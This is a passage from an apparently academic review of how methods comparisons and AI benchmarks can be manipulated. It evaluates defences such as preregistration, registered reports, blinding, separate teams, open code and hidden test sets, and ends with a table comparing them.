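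*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) considers a benchmark designer who wants to serve the public and publishes the item weights, knowing that a laboratory will work on whatever they reward. Good weights maximise the social value of the resulting improvements, minus the laboratory's effort and the burden of the risk it bears when scores are noisy. Tuning to the benchmark is a predictable response to these incentives, and the designer tries to make it useful instead of forbidding it.

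A common benchmark could narrow what a field works on. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) describes how it can draw competing developers towards the same capabilities, although competition would otherwise encourage them to specialise.

### Defences that the team runs itself

Requiring several criteria gives little protection unless the team must also report every data set. Suppose the team reports two criteria, and its leads on them each have a standard deviation of 3 points across data sets, with a correlation of 0.5. If the team keeps the best 10 of 20 data sets by the average of the two leads, it can expect a false lead of about 2 points on each criterion. The second criterion would then only give false reassurance to a reader who had asked for it.

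A sensitivity check can also make a dishonest result look better. The team could leave out each of its ten published data sets in turn. Even without the most favourable one, the average lead would be about 1.9 points, so the paper could truthfully report that no single data set decides the result. The check would expose the selection only if it included the ten data sets the team had dropped. A referee can ask for specific changes, such as another criterion or a tuned competitor, and these are harder to fake because the team didn't choose them.

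Nießl and colleagues admit that testing on a rival's evaluation doesn't protect against systematic manipulation either. A team can tune its method to the rival's design and present the last run as the first, which leaves no trace in the paper. Dates can rule this out if the team released its program before the rival published its design and hasn't changed the program since.

### Defences that other people run

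A cheat has less control over a neutral comparison, because they would have to hide their stake in a method or find a partner who has none, and that partner could expose them. It is easier to publish an exaggerated result and hope that nobody checks it. *On "confirmatory" methodological research in statistics and related fields* (Lange, Wilcke and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 115 articles from two biostatistics journals and found that 106 evaluated a method proposed in the same article, while only nine compared existing methods alone.

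Outside testing on hidden questions is harder to cheat because the developer has to obtain the questions, exploit repeated feedback or submit a different version from the one it releases. Contracts can forbid all three, and limits on feedback such as the Ladder make exploiting it slower. Others discovered the customised Llama 4 Maverick because they could run the released model. A company that sells access only through its own servers would be harder to catch, since it could change the model without changing its name.

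### Preregistration and its gap

Researchers can also preregister a study by depositing a dated plan in a public archive, so that readers can later see whether they dropped data sets or switched criteria. To get the result it wants from a rigged comparison that it has preregistered, a team has to break its plan publicly or write a plan that it knows will succeed.

The second option is easy in research on methods. A statistician can run a simulation overnight, adjust it until the favoured method wins, and register it the next morning, whereas a drug company can't secretly treat 500 patients and then register the trial as if it hadn't begun. The official run of the simulation will then confirm the result, and will reproduce it exactly if the statistician keeps the same random seed. *Pitfalls and potentials in simulation studies*, the paper that introduced AINET, acknowledges this gap. Having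 someone else draw the seed after registration would stop the statistician from relying on a lucky one, but not from choosing settings in which the favoured method really does better. Public data sets leave the same gap, since anyone can analyse them before registering.

Protocol templates can narrow it slightly. Sauer names a framework by Siepe and colleagues (2024), written for simulation studies in psychological methods, as one of the few templates available. Lange and colleagues offer a general list of items for both real and simulated data. The list covers the rules for choosing data sets, the tuning of each method, backup plans for failed runs and the researchers' stake in the methods. It also covers what the researchers already know about the data and how many preliminary analyses or simulations they have run.

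A cheat can answer that last item falsely. But a team that could previously stay silent now has to lie in writing, and a colleague or an old file could later prove the lie. The item also reminds honest researchers that a trial run counts as prior knowledge. They can still change their plans if they publish a dated amendment and explain what they had seen.

There is little direct evidence on how well any of this works for comparisons of methods. Pawel, Kook and Reeve point to evidence that protocols reduce questionable practices in other fields, but say it is unclear whether the benefit carries over to simulation studies. In psychology, badges for preregistered papers were followed by a large increase in preregistration. This shows that researchers respond to incentives, but it doesn't show that their results became more reliable. In the survey by Lange and colleagues, only one of the 115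 articles stated its hypotheses explicitly, although many authors described their results as "expected". With so few stated hypotheses, it would be hard to measure how often researchers depart from their plans.

### Registered reports

A registered report adds peer review before the results are known. Boulesteix and colleagues describe the version that the journal *Cortex* introduced. Reviewers first assess the question and the planned analysis. If they approve, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the outcome. The team then does the study, and the same reviewers check that it followed the plan. Discussions of preregistration don't always distinguish registered reports from depositing a plan, as *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) points out for research on language technology.

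The promise removes much of the pressure on honest researchers to find a winning method. It does less to deter a company that wants to sell its method, because an unfavourable paper could still hurt sales.

The early review may be more useful against such a company. If the company has secretly rehearsed its simulation, the reviewers can ask for another competing method, a wider range of settings or data sets that they choose themselves. The rehearsed result may not hold under these changes. The company could then rehearse the revised plan too and withdraw if the result is bad, so reviewers would have to withhold some of the data until the plan is final. A journal could also discourage withdrawal by publishing a notice of withdrawn studies.

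### Hidden names and separate teams

Researchers who compare methods can hide the methods' names from the analysts, much as physicists often analyse data without seeing the result they are hoping for. A colleague replaces the names with A, B and C, and the analysts choose the criteria, the averages and the treatment of odd results before they learn which method is which. Boulesteix and colleagues would also withhold error messages that identify a method. Sauer notes that somebody may still need to know the names to find out why a run failed, so the team has to divide the work.

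Blinding guards against wishful thinking, but a cheat can often work out which method is which. The developers of the new classifier remember that it scored 91% at hospital 1, so they will recognise that result whatever letter replaces the classifier's name. They may also hold the key that matches letters to methods. Blinding is stronger if an outsider keeps the key and the developers haven't seen the data before. It still comes too late to affect how the team chose the data or tuned the methods.

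Separate teams can protect those earlier stages. In a 2020 study by Kreutz and colleagues, one research group simulated the data and an independent group analysed them. Sauer cites it as an example of keeping the people who set the methods' parameters from knowing how the data were generated. Neither group can then tune a favoured method to the simulation without the other's help, but the group that simulates the data could still choose settings that suit a method it has a stake in. Readers also have to take the separation on trust.

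### Open code

Published code exposes some tricks, such as running DBSCAN with default settings, simulating only a narrow range or counting a failed run as zero. The code also lets others repeat the comparison on fresh data, which Komiyama and Maehara's inspector needs to do.

However, the code shows only what the team chose to release. A team that tested 20 data sets can publish a program that loads ten, and that program will reproduce the paper's results perfectly. *Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* (2020) lists ways other than preregistration to reveal selective reporting, including open data and code, a statement that the authors have disclosed everything relevant, and robustness analyses. Its example of harmful selection is a woman who takes 100 pregnancy tests and reports only the one that came out positive. Sharing that test wouldn't reveal the other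 99, and a dishonest person could still sign the statement.

According to Lange and colleagues, most leading statistics journals encourage authors to share data and code but don't require it, and very few check that the code reproduces the results. The *Biometrical Journal* and the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* are exceptions. Such checks catch mistakes and invented numbers, but not selection the authors made before writing the final program.

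### The defences compared

| Defence | Effect on honest error | Effect on deliberate manipulation | Remaining gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Many data sets | Strong | Strong against tuning if others fix the list, otherwise weak | Dropped data sets, training on public test items |
| Several criteria | Moderate | Weak unless others fix the criteria | Dropped criteria or data sets |
| Sensitivity checks | Good for fragile results | Weak unless others choose the changes | Harmless changes, tuning to the data |
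| Neutral comparison | Strong if the team is skilled | Strong, since the cheat needs a partner or a hidden stake | Few such studies, private ties |
| Rival's evaluation | Good if used once | Weak if the design is already public | Secret repeats |
| Outside test on hidden data | Strong | Strong, since cheating means a leak, a swapped version or misuse of feedback | Access, funding, changed models |
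| Preregistration | Good, but little direct evidence | Weak for simulations and public data | Running the study before registering it |
| Registered report | Good, with less pressure to win | Moderate if reviewers change the design | Rehearsal, withdrawal |
| Hidden method names | Good during analysis | Weak if the team can recognise its method | Earlier choices of data and tuning |
| Separate teams | Good for data and tuning | Moderate, since both teams may have to cooperate | Shared interests, unverified separation |
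| Open code | Good for finding mistakes | Moderate if others rerun it on fresh data | Unpublished runs |
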